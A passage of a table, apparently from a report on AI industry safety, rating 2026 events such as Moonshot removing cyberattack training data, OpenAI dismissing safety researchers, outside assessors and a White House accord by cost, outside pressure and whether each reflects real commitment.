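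| Moonshot removes cyberattack training material, 2026 | About a sixth of the gain in hacking skill | None known | No, though the sacrifice was small |
| OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers, 2026 | Not a safety change | The reason is in dispute | Too early to call |
| Anthropic and OpenAI admit outside assessors, 2026 | Unknown | Yes, although Anthropic's outside reviews began earlier | Too early to call |
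| Six companies sign the White House accord, 2026 | Unknown | Yes, security failures and possible regulation | Too early to call |
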